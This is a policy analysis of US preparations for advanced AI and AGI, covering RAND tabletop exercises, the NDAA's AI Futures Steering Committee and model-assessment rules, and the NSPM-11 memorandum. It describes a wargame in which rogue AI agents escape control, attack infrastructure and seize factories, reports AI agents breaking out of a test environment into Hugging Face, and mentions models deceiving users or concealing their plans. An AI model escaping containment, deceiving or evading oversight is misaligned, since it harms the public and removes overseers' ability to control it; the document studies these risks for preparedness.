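The Robot Insurgency scenario begins with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power control systems. The attack kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts services across the country, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible until a week later, when players learn that AI agents beyond anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents have spread through the world's networks and begun taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

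RAND ran this scenario four times, beginning in spring 2025, with a total of 50 players. In the first turn, they had to decide whom to blame, how to respond and how to prevent another attack. Smith and colleagues found that players' responses differed widely depending on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, players regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would urgently need China's help to lock down networks, close cooperation that Washington could hardly ask for while mobilising against China.

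Players therefore looked for measures that made sense whoever the attacker was. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

All four groups wanted to shut down suspect machines but doubted that the government could. Players did not know which systems were most vulnerable, so they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical infrastructure sectors. They would have needed help from the companies that made and operated the machines, some of them abroad. Some players suggested building physical shutdown switches into the machines. In two games, discussion of the switches also raised concerns about security and civil rights.

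Once the groups knew that a rogue AI was responsible, they all wanted to attack it, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which can destroy electronics over a wide area. Every group also wanted to cooperate with China, and players wished that the two governments had set up a back channel beforehand. Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players thought citizens might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed to recover.

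The players found many other capabilities missing. They wanted a quick way to analyse AI models and trace their origin, options for deterring states that might exploit the chaos, rules of engagement for an opponent that exists mainly in cyberspace, and backup systems for finance, food and health care. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. A response plan that began with a conference call to infrastructure operators could therefore fail at the first step.

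### Checking a developer's claims

In the Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs, which would have involved 60 to 96 players at the usual 10 to 16 a game.

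Players had to judge whether China's timetable was realistic and whether the American company was right about its own model. They often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation to help American developers, and some considered giving them access to sensitive or even classified data. Players who worried mainly about falling behind China wanted to slow China down or speed the United States up, while those who worried more about the technology's safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

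The two camps had heard the same briefing, so better intelligence about the Chinese programme might not have resolved their disagreement. They also defined AGI differently, which led them to different estimates of how much time the government had. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

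Players wanted the government to be able to check technical claims about AI at home and abroad, and to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They also wanted an agreed framework for working with developers. Less than a year after the report came out, the dispute over whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI showed how hard it can be to settle such a claim, even when outsiders can test the model.

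A government can find it even harder to judge a developer it has funded. RAND's European branch, Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, adapted the games for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed frontier model, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards and open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

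In the first turn, players could pressure FlowGPT's developer, but only by admitting that the state had backed a product it had failed to govern. They had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's risk assessments. With the second model, they lost their leverage because no company can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

The officials also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. They wanted thresholds agreed in advance, like the instrument readings at which a nuclear plant must declare an emergency. They also lacked a survey of weak points in national infrastructure, practical advice for the organisations most at risk, and international arrangements that could start work quickly. Public funding might embarrass a government, but it might also help, because the government could make disclosure a condition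 of the funding.

### Containing a virus designed with AI

The Viral Uplift scenario concerns the misuse of AI to create biological weapons. The accidental release of an AI-generated virus causes a global pandemic, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of the scenario with 119 senior officials, analysts and specialists.

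Players had to judge whether AI had made an existing danger worse or created a new one. If AI mostly helps people who already have the skill to make a pathogen, intelligence agencies can concentrate on finding those people, but if it lets many more people make one, restricting the models becomes more attractive. Players debated which approach was more promising, how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security, and where to set the thresholds for deterrence and escalation.

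Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted closer monitoring of the spread of such weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Early warning is useful whichever side of the argument about AI is right. A laboratory can detect an unfamiliar virus in wastewater without knowing whether an AI designed it, and the same monitoring would help with a natural outbreak. But monitoring can only detect a virus that is already spreading, so officials would still have to decide whether to restrict the models.

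### What the exercises can show

Games like these are good at finding gaps, even with a small sample. If an experienced official wants to shut down a fleet of robots and cannot say which office would give the order, that is reason enough to look for the office. Somebody still has to check whether a reported gap is real, because the player may not know about an existing capability.

The games cannot measure how likely a crisis is. Girven describes their goal as preparedness rather than prediction. The attack in Robot Insurgency takes place in late 2025 or early 2026, and no such attack happened then, but this does not count against the game because it was not a forecast. Running it many more times would not improve estimates of the danger from rogue AI.

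The players were also not a representative sample of the people who would be in charge. Of the 50 in Robot Insurgency, 33 were analysts from RAND or other organisations and 17 were current or former government officials. Eleven of the officials played in the same game, while another game had only one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. RAND looked for people from agencies concerned with AI or national security, and for others who had shown an interest in AI. The players' choices may be a poor guide to those of a real cabinet, whose members would be dealing with domestic politics and might never have thought about a rogue AI.

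The script also produces some of the findings. Smith and colleagues conclude that rapid attribution is a central need, but their scenario hides the attacker's identity, and players must then decide how to respond. Unsurprisingly, players in a pandemic scenario want biological surveillance. Results that the script did not prompt, such as one group's warning about compromised communications, are more informative. Because all the players represent the United States, a game can show that they want China's help but not whether China would give it.

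The companies that would have to carry out many of the decisions have no seats on the Principals Committee either. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) addresses part of this gap. It uses five tabletop exercises and interviews to study what business and civil society could do about risks that governments alone are unlikely to manage in time.

A two-hour crisis exercise also suits some of Mitre and Predd's problems better than others. The American reports cover a rogue AI, a race with China and a biological weapon. A gradual shift in military power has no single moment that would prompt the national security adviser to call a meeting, so officials who relied on these exercises alone could neglect it.

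Groups that separately faced a rogue AI, a company's claim of AGI and a misused European model all wanted governments to have quick access to independent technical expertise. Their agreement is better evidence than the result of any one scenario, but RAND helped design all these games, and in the American ones its analysts interpreted the notes, including needs that players had only implied. The centre's donors include Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI, although RAND says that donors do not influence its findings.

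*AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a workshop that Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister, co-hosted in spring 2025. It concludes that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. This agrees with RAND's general case for planning, but it does not show that RAND's players asked for the right capabilities.

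RAND's researchers acknowledge several of these limits. Smith and colleagues call their report an initial view and say their list of capabilities is not exhaustive. They made small changes to the scenario between runs, so the four games were not exact repetitions. They are also waiting to judge which policies are best until they have analysed enough runs.

Players can't really fail a Day After AGI game the way a nuclear plant can fail its emergency exercise, because they have no existing plan to carry out and RAND sets no standard for them to meet. The researchers want to take next steps that would come closer to a test, by running Robot Insurgency again with players who can quickly trace the attack and by giving players finished playbooks to criticise. If groups that could trace the attack made better decisions than groups that could not, officials would have a reason to pay for the capability.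 Otherwise, the money might be better spent elsewhere.

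## The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee

Congress has ordered the Pentagon to start writing the kind of plan that players in RAND's exercises lacked. Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, the yearly American defence policy law, took effect on 18 December 2025 and requires the defence secretary to create an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. The committee's first duty is to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI.

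### Who sits on the committee and what they must do

The co-chairs are the deputy secretary of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces. The statute, which the legal database AGORA reproduces as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), names eleven other members by office. Six are the deputies to the heads of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. Four are the under secretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget. The last is the chief digital and AI officer, who leads the department's adoption of AI.

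The under secretary for policy, who helps decide whether new autonomous weapons can go ahead, is not on the list of members. The commanders who would fight a war with these systems are not on it either, although the law requires the committee to study how AI would affect them. The defence secretary can add representatives of both.

The committee has six duties:

1. Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing systems beyond today's most advanced AI, and for reducing their risks.
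2. Forecast the technologies that could lead to AGI, including frontier models, AI agents, new chips and neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain).
3. Assess where adversaries are taking military AI, including any attempt to build AGI.
4. Study how advanced AI in the Pentagon's networks would affect doctrine, training, resources and future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with measurable goals, estimates of the money and people required, and ways for humans to override the systems.
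6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and develop defences against it.

These duties only partly cover Mitre's five security problems. The committee must consider new weapons in enemy hands and the wider military effects of AI. But its threat analysis covers only what adversaries do with AI, so only the duties on risk and human override apply to an AI system that escapes everyone's control, and they do so indirectly. Congress has not required the committee to study how China might react to American preparations, though the first duty is broad enough to allow it.

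The law required the defence secretary to create the committee by 1 April 2026. The deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee must meet at least once every three months until it ends on 31 December 2027.

The committee has no legal power to spend money or give orders, so it relies on its members' existing powers, such as the deputy secretary's power to sign directives. A recommendation that needed a new item in the defence budget would take longer. If it appeared in the January 2027 report, the armed services could include it in their budget proposals that summer, and the money would normally arrive in October 2028, nine months after the committee had ended. Under the constant-chance model used earlier, the probability of AGI arriving in the 20 months between the report and the money is about 44% if the median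 wait is 2 years, 18% if it is 6 years and 5% if it is 24 years. This is a reason for the committee to prioritise measures that the department can carry out with existing money and staff.

### How the law differs from Senator Rounds's bill

The committee began as a proposal in Senate bill *S. 2604*, which Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced on 31 July 2025. The enacted law kept the bill's membership, co-chairs and three dates but changed much of the rest.

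| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Subject | AGI | Systems more advanced than any existing ones, including AGI |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Duties | Five | Six |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |
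| Safeguards | Ethical and policy guardrails | Also technical guardrails, oversight by commanders and human override |
| Paying for adoption | Purchase commitments, loans, loan guarantees and partnerships with companies | Broad estimates of funding, personnel and infrastructure |

Rounds's bill assumed that the Pentagon would adopt AGI and required the committee to work out how to finance it. The law focuses more on whether the department can evaluate and control such a system. It omits the bill's details about loans and purchase commitments, which might have helped the Pentagon obtain computing power quickly.

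The definition was probably removed deliberately, since an earlier version of the NDAA defined AGI in Rounds's terms, as Kraus (2026) notes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Readers of the final text have had to find their own definitions. Kraus describes AGI as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* uses a stricter definition from IBM, which requires the system to match people at any task. An official could argue that GPT-6 Astra already qualifies under Rounds's wording, because the bill required only the "potential" to match human intelligence, or use IBM's wording to argue that AGI is still a long way off.

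For now, the omission does little harm. Nothing in Section 1535, including funding or new powers for officials, is triggered automatically when AGI arrives, so the committee can do its work without settling whether a particular model counts as AGI.

Congress will need a definition of AGI to use the committee's report. If the committee concludes that AGI is ten years away, legislators will need to know which abilities it thinks are missing. A later law that tied a duty or an emergency power to AGI would also need a definition. The committee could supply one, preferably by describing the abilities that would require the Pentagon to act.

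The baseline for the committee's first duty also changes over time. The duty covers systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, and by the following autumn newer systems had surpassed the most advanced one of December 2025. A policy that took a year to write could be about models already in use by the time officials signed it. The committee's wider strategy could still cover those models, and a separate part of the NDAA deals with testing them.

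### Testing the models the Pentagon uses

Section 1533 creates a team, led by the chief digital and AI officer, to develop a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) lists the framework's required contents, including performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The framework must also let the Pentagon rely on assessments by other federal agencies. This could save a lot of time if civilian agencies have already tested a model the Pentagon wants.

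The team had to be in place by 1 June 2026. It has until 1 June 2027 to finish the framework, and the Pentagon has until 1 January 2028 to assess all its major AI systems. These deadlines fit badly with the Steering Committee's schedule, because the committee has to report four months before the framework is due and dissolves the day before the assessments are due.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users in the department each year, supports military operations or other departmental work, and is connected to an information system whose failure or compromise would be serious. Systems used solely for research, development, testing or evaluation do not count. The limits save the team from assessing every small tool and unfinished experiment. But in *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) argue that the exclusions may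 leave out the Pentagon's most advanced and consequential systems.

For example, if a military unit of forty people were among the vetted users of Astra's most dangerous hacking abilities, the law would not require the Pentagon to assess their system as a major one, however much damage it could do. The research exclusion has a similar weakness, because dangerous behaviour can begin in a test. The Hungarian newspaper Népszava's *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped a closed test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models and data. The Pentagon could assess small or experimental systems voluntarily, and Basumallik and colleagues want Congress to ask how it plans to do so.

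Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, is in charge of the assessments and is also responsible for getting people to use AI. He said in September that up to two million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for frontier models, compared with perhaps 80,000 who used AI before it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official* reports that he also rejected calls to slow AI development, calling "unilateral disarmament" the wrong approach. Because he runs the platform, he knows where its problems are, but he also has an incentive not to find too many.

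In his AI strategy of January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Kraus concludes that the Pentagon might apply the assessment framework with less emphasis on safety than the statute suggests. Congress left room for this by requiring standards without setting a minimum score.

### Could the committee force the Pentagon to act?

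Basumallik and colleagues argue that the Steering Committee could make AGI a higher priority in a department where hundreds of programmes compete for attention. The Pentagon has used senior committees this way before, for software modernisation and autonomous systems. They also say the committee could instead become an exercise in satisfying Congress, in which junior staff write an acceptable report and leave the difficult disagreements for later.

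Several features make the second outcome more likely. The committee has six duties but may meet only three or four times before its report is due. Congress gave it no dedicated staff or budget, while the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget plan included $13.4 billion for autonomous systems (Axios, 2026). Its members have some of the fullest schedules in the department, and they may send subordinates who cannot make commitments for their organisations.

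The members' seniority is also the best argument for the committee. A specialist office could forecast AI progress better, but it could not make the Army and the Navy change their plans. If the co-chairs took an interest, they could borrow analysts from their own offices and settle a dispute between the services in one meeting. The committee also costs little money, so even planners who expect AGI in the 2040s have little reason to object to it. It mainly requires the time of a few senior people, which neither legislation nor funding can guarantee.

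Basumallik and colleagues put much of their hope in the 11 months after the report, when the committee could update its policies and get the services to carry them out. However, the law requires no further deliverable in that period, so they think Congress will have to keep up the pressure with letters, hearings and requests for briefings. An alternative is to require briefings by law, as Section 1533 does. Under that section, the Pentagon must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each major step, whereas Section 1535 requires nothing before the final report.

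### No public sign of a first meeting

As of 30 June 2026, three months after the legal deadline, Basumallik and colleagues knew of no public material indicating whether the committee existed or had met. No public confirmation seems to have appeared since. The Pentagon may still have complied, because the law does not require it to announce the committee's creation or its meetings, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has.

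Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Hegseth on 3 March asking for a staff briefing within 60 days on the Pentagon's plans for the committee. In the letter, included in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), he suggested six subjects for the briefing, all concerning China. Banks asked how accurately the Pentagon could estimate the gap between Chinese and American models, and whether AI that improves itself could give one side a lasting lead. He also asked how China might sabotage American developers, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data centre from its power use, cooling or chip purchases.

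These questions are better than the statute's because a reader could tell whether the committee had answered them. Answering many of them would require work by intelligence agencies, and Banks suggested that the committee set priorities for those agencies. His list alone would leave gaps. It covers the risk of Chinese developers losing control of their AI only through questions about their security practices, and it includes nothing on how American commanders would supervise an AGI.

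The 60 days ended in early May. Neither Banks nor the Pentagon appears to have published a reply, though the Pentagon could have briefed staff privately. In May, Banks wrote to the secretaries of state, commerce and the treasury and two White House directors about security threats from advanced AI, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Senator Banks Calls for Strong AI Oversight* (2026). In June, he urged the administration to consider self-improving AI when it tests new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). This is the sustained interest that Basumallik and colleagues hoped for, but the later letters put no direct pressure on the Pentagon.

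### AGI in the fiscal 2027 defence bill

The next NDAA could strengthen the committee or assign its work to someone else. The boldest proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would create an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the chief digital and AI officer. Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina submitted it in June, but it may not get a vote because the House Rules Committee chooses which amendments members can consider.

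Harrigan's text is much closer to a usable plan than Section 1535. It would require the Pentagon to run wargames and tabletop exercises on AGI, write response plans for the crises covered in them, and identify any missing legal authority, personnel or relationships. The response plans would have to explain how officials would work with AI developers and the owners of large computing clusters. RAND's players lacked such playbooks. Within a year, the department would also need a way to bring the findings into its war plans.

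The amendment defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds human experts in a wide variety of fields, including cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and self-improvement. More usefully, it would have the Pentagon define tiers of AGI by the abilities that matter most to national security. An official could set a response for each tier, although the amendment does not.

Harrigan would also require at least half the technical staff to have a graduate education in AI or a related field, or equivalent experience, and would have staff spend at least 90 days working at AI laboratories and companies. Rotations through AI companies would keep officials up to date but might also make them sympathetic to firms whose claims they have to check. The text doesn't specify a sum, so the Pentagon would still have to find the funds.

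Giving the work to one office would make clear who is responsible. With Honor's *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026), a set of proposals from a group that supports veterans in politics, would likewise add AGI threats to the chief digital and AI officer's responsibilities. It would also add an assessment of China's progress towards AGI to the Pentagon's annual report on the Chinese military. But the chief digital and AI officer is only one of the Steering Committee's thirteen named members and has less authority over the armed services than its co-chairs. The amendment does not specify how the office and the committee would work together while both exist.

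Most of the AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues describe in the two chambers' bills concern nearer-term problems. They cover large-scale use of AI agents, competition among suppliers, incident reporting within the Pentagon and policy on autonomous weapons. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft, also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. The Senate committee's bill includes both rules emphasising human judgment and an instruction to "maximize uses" of the new technologies, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

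None of this is law yet. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reports, but the Senate could not move its own version to a vote. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an article by the law firm Holland & Knight, described negotiations as still open in mid-November, with final votes unlikely before December. It listed total spending, the conflict with Iran and military procurement among the main disputes. AGI was not one of them, so a provision on it could be kept or dropped with little debate or attention.

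### Oversight after the midterm elections

Democrats will control both chambers when the new Congress meets in January 2027, four weeks or less before the Steering Committee's report is due. Holland & Knight expects major changes in the leadership of the defence committees and says Democrats have promised intense oversight of the Pentagon, including the contracts and investments it has made since Trump returned to office.

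Some Democrats have already criticised the Pentagon's handling of AI. Senator Richard Blumenthal said it could assess the risks well but had so far avoided the responsibility, Népszava reports. The new chairs may not make time for AGI, because they will also be dealing with Iran and unfinished budgets. Banks, who has asked most persistently about the committee, will be in the minority. He can still write letters and question witnesses, but he will need Democratic support to get a hearing on the subject.

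A good first hearing could be short. Members could ask when the secretary created the committee, how often it has met, which principals attended in person and who is drafting the report. They could also ask the co-chairs which AI abilities would lead them to change a war plan. If the report is late, Congress could do more than send a letter. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's defence bill restricts some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, and legislators could impose the same restriction until the report is delivered.

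Anything new will be harder to fund, since Holland & Knight considers a year-long stopgap budget a distinct possibility. The Pentagon could still assign existing staff to the committee. It may also be able to share work with the White House's new Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report to Trump on AI risks. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as one of the force's vice chairs, and that post also gives him a seat on the Steering Committee.

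If the report proves useful, Congress will have to decide quickly whether to extend the committee. The obvious place to do so is the fiscal 2028 NDAA, but if that law passes as late in the year as the one that created the committee, it will pass less than two weeks before the committee expires.

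## The presidential memorandum on faster military use of AI

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which told the Pentagon to make faster use of AI already on sale. Less than six months earlier, Congress had told the Pentagon to plan for AI that did not yet exist. The memorandum also binds the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role. It replaced one that President Biden had issued in October 2024. It cannot supply new money, and a later president could revoke it as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

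NSPM-11 does not mention AGI. Its value as preparation for AGI depends on whether using today's frontier models widely will help armed forces cope with much more capable ones.

### What the memorandum requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets out four pillars. *Adoption* means making the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". *Adaptation* means using commercial or open-source technology from many suppliers, and customising it or building in-house where security or the mission rules out a commercial product. *Assurance* means that systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and that no company or adversary may be able to disable, degrade or materially change a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. *Accountability* keeps commanders and agency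 heads responsible for how their people use AI, and forbids censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance.

The memorandum defines two properties that would matter a great deal with an AGI. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives, and controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. The memorandum requires both, but engineers may not know how to achieve them.

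Most of the tasks had deadlines of 90 or 120 days.

| Deadline | Task | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September 2026 | Update the directive on autonomous weapons | Defence secretary |
| 3 September 2026 | Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director |
| 3 September 2026 | Plan secure computing facilities and an AI test range | President's science adviser and the budget director |
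| 3 September 2026 | Issue a classified annex | Not stated |
| 3 October 2026 | Speed up the purchase of models from several vendors | Defence secretary and intelligence chiefs |
| 3 October 2026 | Form partnerships to protect developers' models, and start exchanges of data and models between agencies | Defence and energy secretaries, director of national intelligence, head of the National Security Agency (NSA) |
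| 3 October 2026 | Write a training curriculum | Defence secretary and director of national intelligence |
| 3 October 2026 | Begin creating a reserve of outside AI experts | Office of Personnel Management |
| 3 October 2026 | Write a joint risk strategy and standard testing methods | Defence secretary, director of national intelligence, head of the NSA |
| None | End contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Defence secretary and other agency heads |
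| None | Collect intelligence on foreign AI and share it with allies | Director of national intelligence and secretary of state |

The memorandum sets no date for the power to end contracts, so officials could use it at once, although Small Wars Journal (2026) lists it among the 90-day tasks. The power also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant a waiver for up to a year and must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days.

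The memorandum also defines "AI incident response", which covers detecting and recovering from malfunctions and attacks. The public text doesn't assign this work to anyone, though the classified annex may.

### What changed from Biden's memorandum

In his memorandum, NSM-25, Biden also told national security agencies to adopt AI quickly. One of the three aims in its full title, as recorded in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, was "Fostering the Safety, Security, and Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence." A companion framework set detailed rules for agencies.

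| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | A list of specific uses | General bans on censorship, ideological bias and unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Extra scrutiny and minimum risk practices | No list, but a new governance policy to follow |
| Testing | Voluntary tests of frontier models by a civilian standards agency | Methods written by the Pentagon, the NSA and the intelligence agencies for systems they use |
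| Suppliers | Easier procurement | Easier procurement, no supplier power to disable a system, and loss of contracts for repeated breaches |
| Autonomous weapons | Left the 2023 directive in place | Ordered an update and yearly reviews |
| Other countries | Sought shared international norms | Calls for a strategy to share threat analysis with allies |
| Responsibility | Humans remain accountable | Humans remain accountable, through the chain of command |

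In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, a Council on Foreign Relations assessment written with Nguyen, Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, sees more continuity than change. But he doubts whether people will trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible use. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, is much more critical. Its *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that agencies have lost the framework's concrete steps without an equivalent replacement. It also objects to the reference to the privacy of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens.

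Both readings are partly right. The principles largely survive, but officials can no longer consult Biden's list to check whether a particular use is forbidden. That list barred agencies from using AI to remove people from steps critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Congress endorsed a similar principle in December 2024, though only as a statement of policy.

For AGI, the change in testing may matter most. NSM-25 directed the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests were to cover hacking, help with biological and chemical weapons, and the ability to automate the development of other dangerous models. If run well, they would have given the government some warning of AGI. NSPM-11 is mostly about whether the systems agencies buy will work as intended, and it gives the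 Commerce Department no task. The department can still test a model if the developer agrees.

### The case that early use builds readiness

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already promised an "AI-first" force "across all components, from front to back" in a January 2026 strategy memo, as KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts. He wanted new commercial models available to users within 30 days of public release. He also gave contracting officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts.

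The clearest result is the GenAI.mil platform, which opened in December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. The department plans to add more models. In September, Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer, put weekly users at up to two million, which would be roughly two-thirds of the department's military and civilian staff. That figure is weak evidence of how well they use the platform, because someone who asks a chatbot to shorten an email counts the same as an analyst who relies on one all day.

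Suppose the first AGI is a commercial model, the successor to one the armed forces already use. The Pentagon would already have secure networks to run it on, a contract with its developer, and staff with some idea of when to distrust its answers. Trials could begin within weeks. A military that had waited to adopt AI would still have to arrange all of this, and a new budget item alone normally takes two years. If Mitre is right that adopting a technology matters more than inventing it, that delay could harm a country more than having slightly worse models.

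Wide use also exposes failures while they do little harm, as when a supply clerk catches a model inventing a part number. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in the Council's assessment that the government already depends on AI it did not design and cannot replicate. In his view, the government can best manage that dependence by buying from several competing suppliers, writing conditions into contracts and building its own means of testing. Even Rocco, who wrote *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* for an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, welcomed the updated policies and the plans to hire more technical staff.

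This case is strongest for networks, contracts and trained people, which would be useful with almost any later model, whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2050. It is weaker for users' experience, because someone who has learned to spot a chatbot's errors may not have learned to supervise a system that plans for weeks or conceals what it is doing.

### The case that dependence comes before testing

People may stop checking a model after it has worked well for two years. Staff could also lose the ability to do the work themselves, so switching off a suspect system would stop an operation. The danger would grow as models improved, because commanders would give better models more important work.

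The Government Accountability Office found weaknesses in the Pentagon's supervision of AI in October 2026. It surveyed officials responsible for ten of more than 300 projects, including tools that identify targets. According to KJZZ, four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage, so the staffing figures are stronger evidence. The division that helps teach the principles was allowed to hire ten people in 2023, but it had filled only three of the posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the rest.

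The timetable has the same weakness. NSPM-11's testing methods were due ten months after GenAI.mil opened, and the assessment framework that Congress required is not due until June 2027. The test range depends on appropriations, so it could come even later. An agency with a contract in place can get a new model in weeks, so models will be used before they are tested unless officials deliberately hold some uses back.

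The rule against suppliers disabling a system could also delay fixes to a faulty model. It protects commanders from a company that changes its mind during a war, but a developer that found its model deceiving users would need the government's approval before materially changing the deployed copy. Officials could agree on a procedure for approving such changes within hours, but the memorandum does not require one.

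This is a good argument for letting a unit depend on a model only after the unit has shown that it can keep working with the model switched off, though it gives little reason to avoid chatbots for office work.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

The Pentagon has had separate rules for autonomous weapons since November 2012, when Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

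The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. In a 2018 paper, the US government explained that the appropriate level of human judgment varies with the weapon and the setting, and that people can exercise judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. For example, a warship's gun can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which may arrive too fast for a sailor to react. The captain exercises judgment by switching the gun to automatic, knowing what it will fire at and whether friendly aircraft are near. Doing the same beside a busy civilian airport might not meet the standard, even though the gun would work the same way.

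Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them. The directive exempts some systems, including certain defences for bases and vehicles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. Engineers must test each weapon under realistic conditions, and test it again if its behaviour changes, for example through machine learning. Retesting could become demanding if weapons relied on commercial models that developers replace every few months.

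Much of the military's new AI does not fire weapons. If software ranks a hundred targets and an officer approves them all within minutes, the officer has still selected the targets under the directive, even without time to examine them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), therefore argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that combines sensor data and chooses targets as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers to update the existing definitions. An AGI that planned a whole campaign for officers to approve could fall outside the current definitions.

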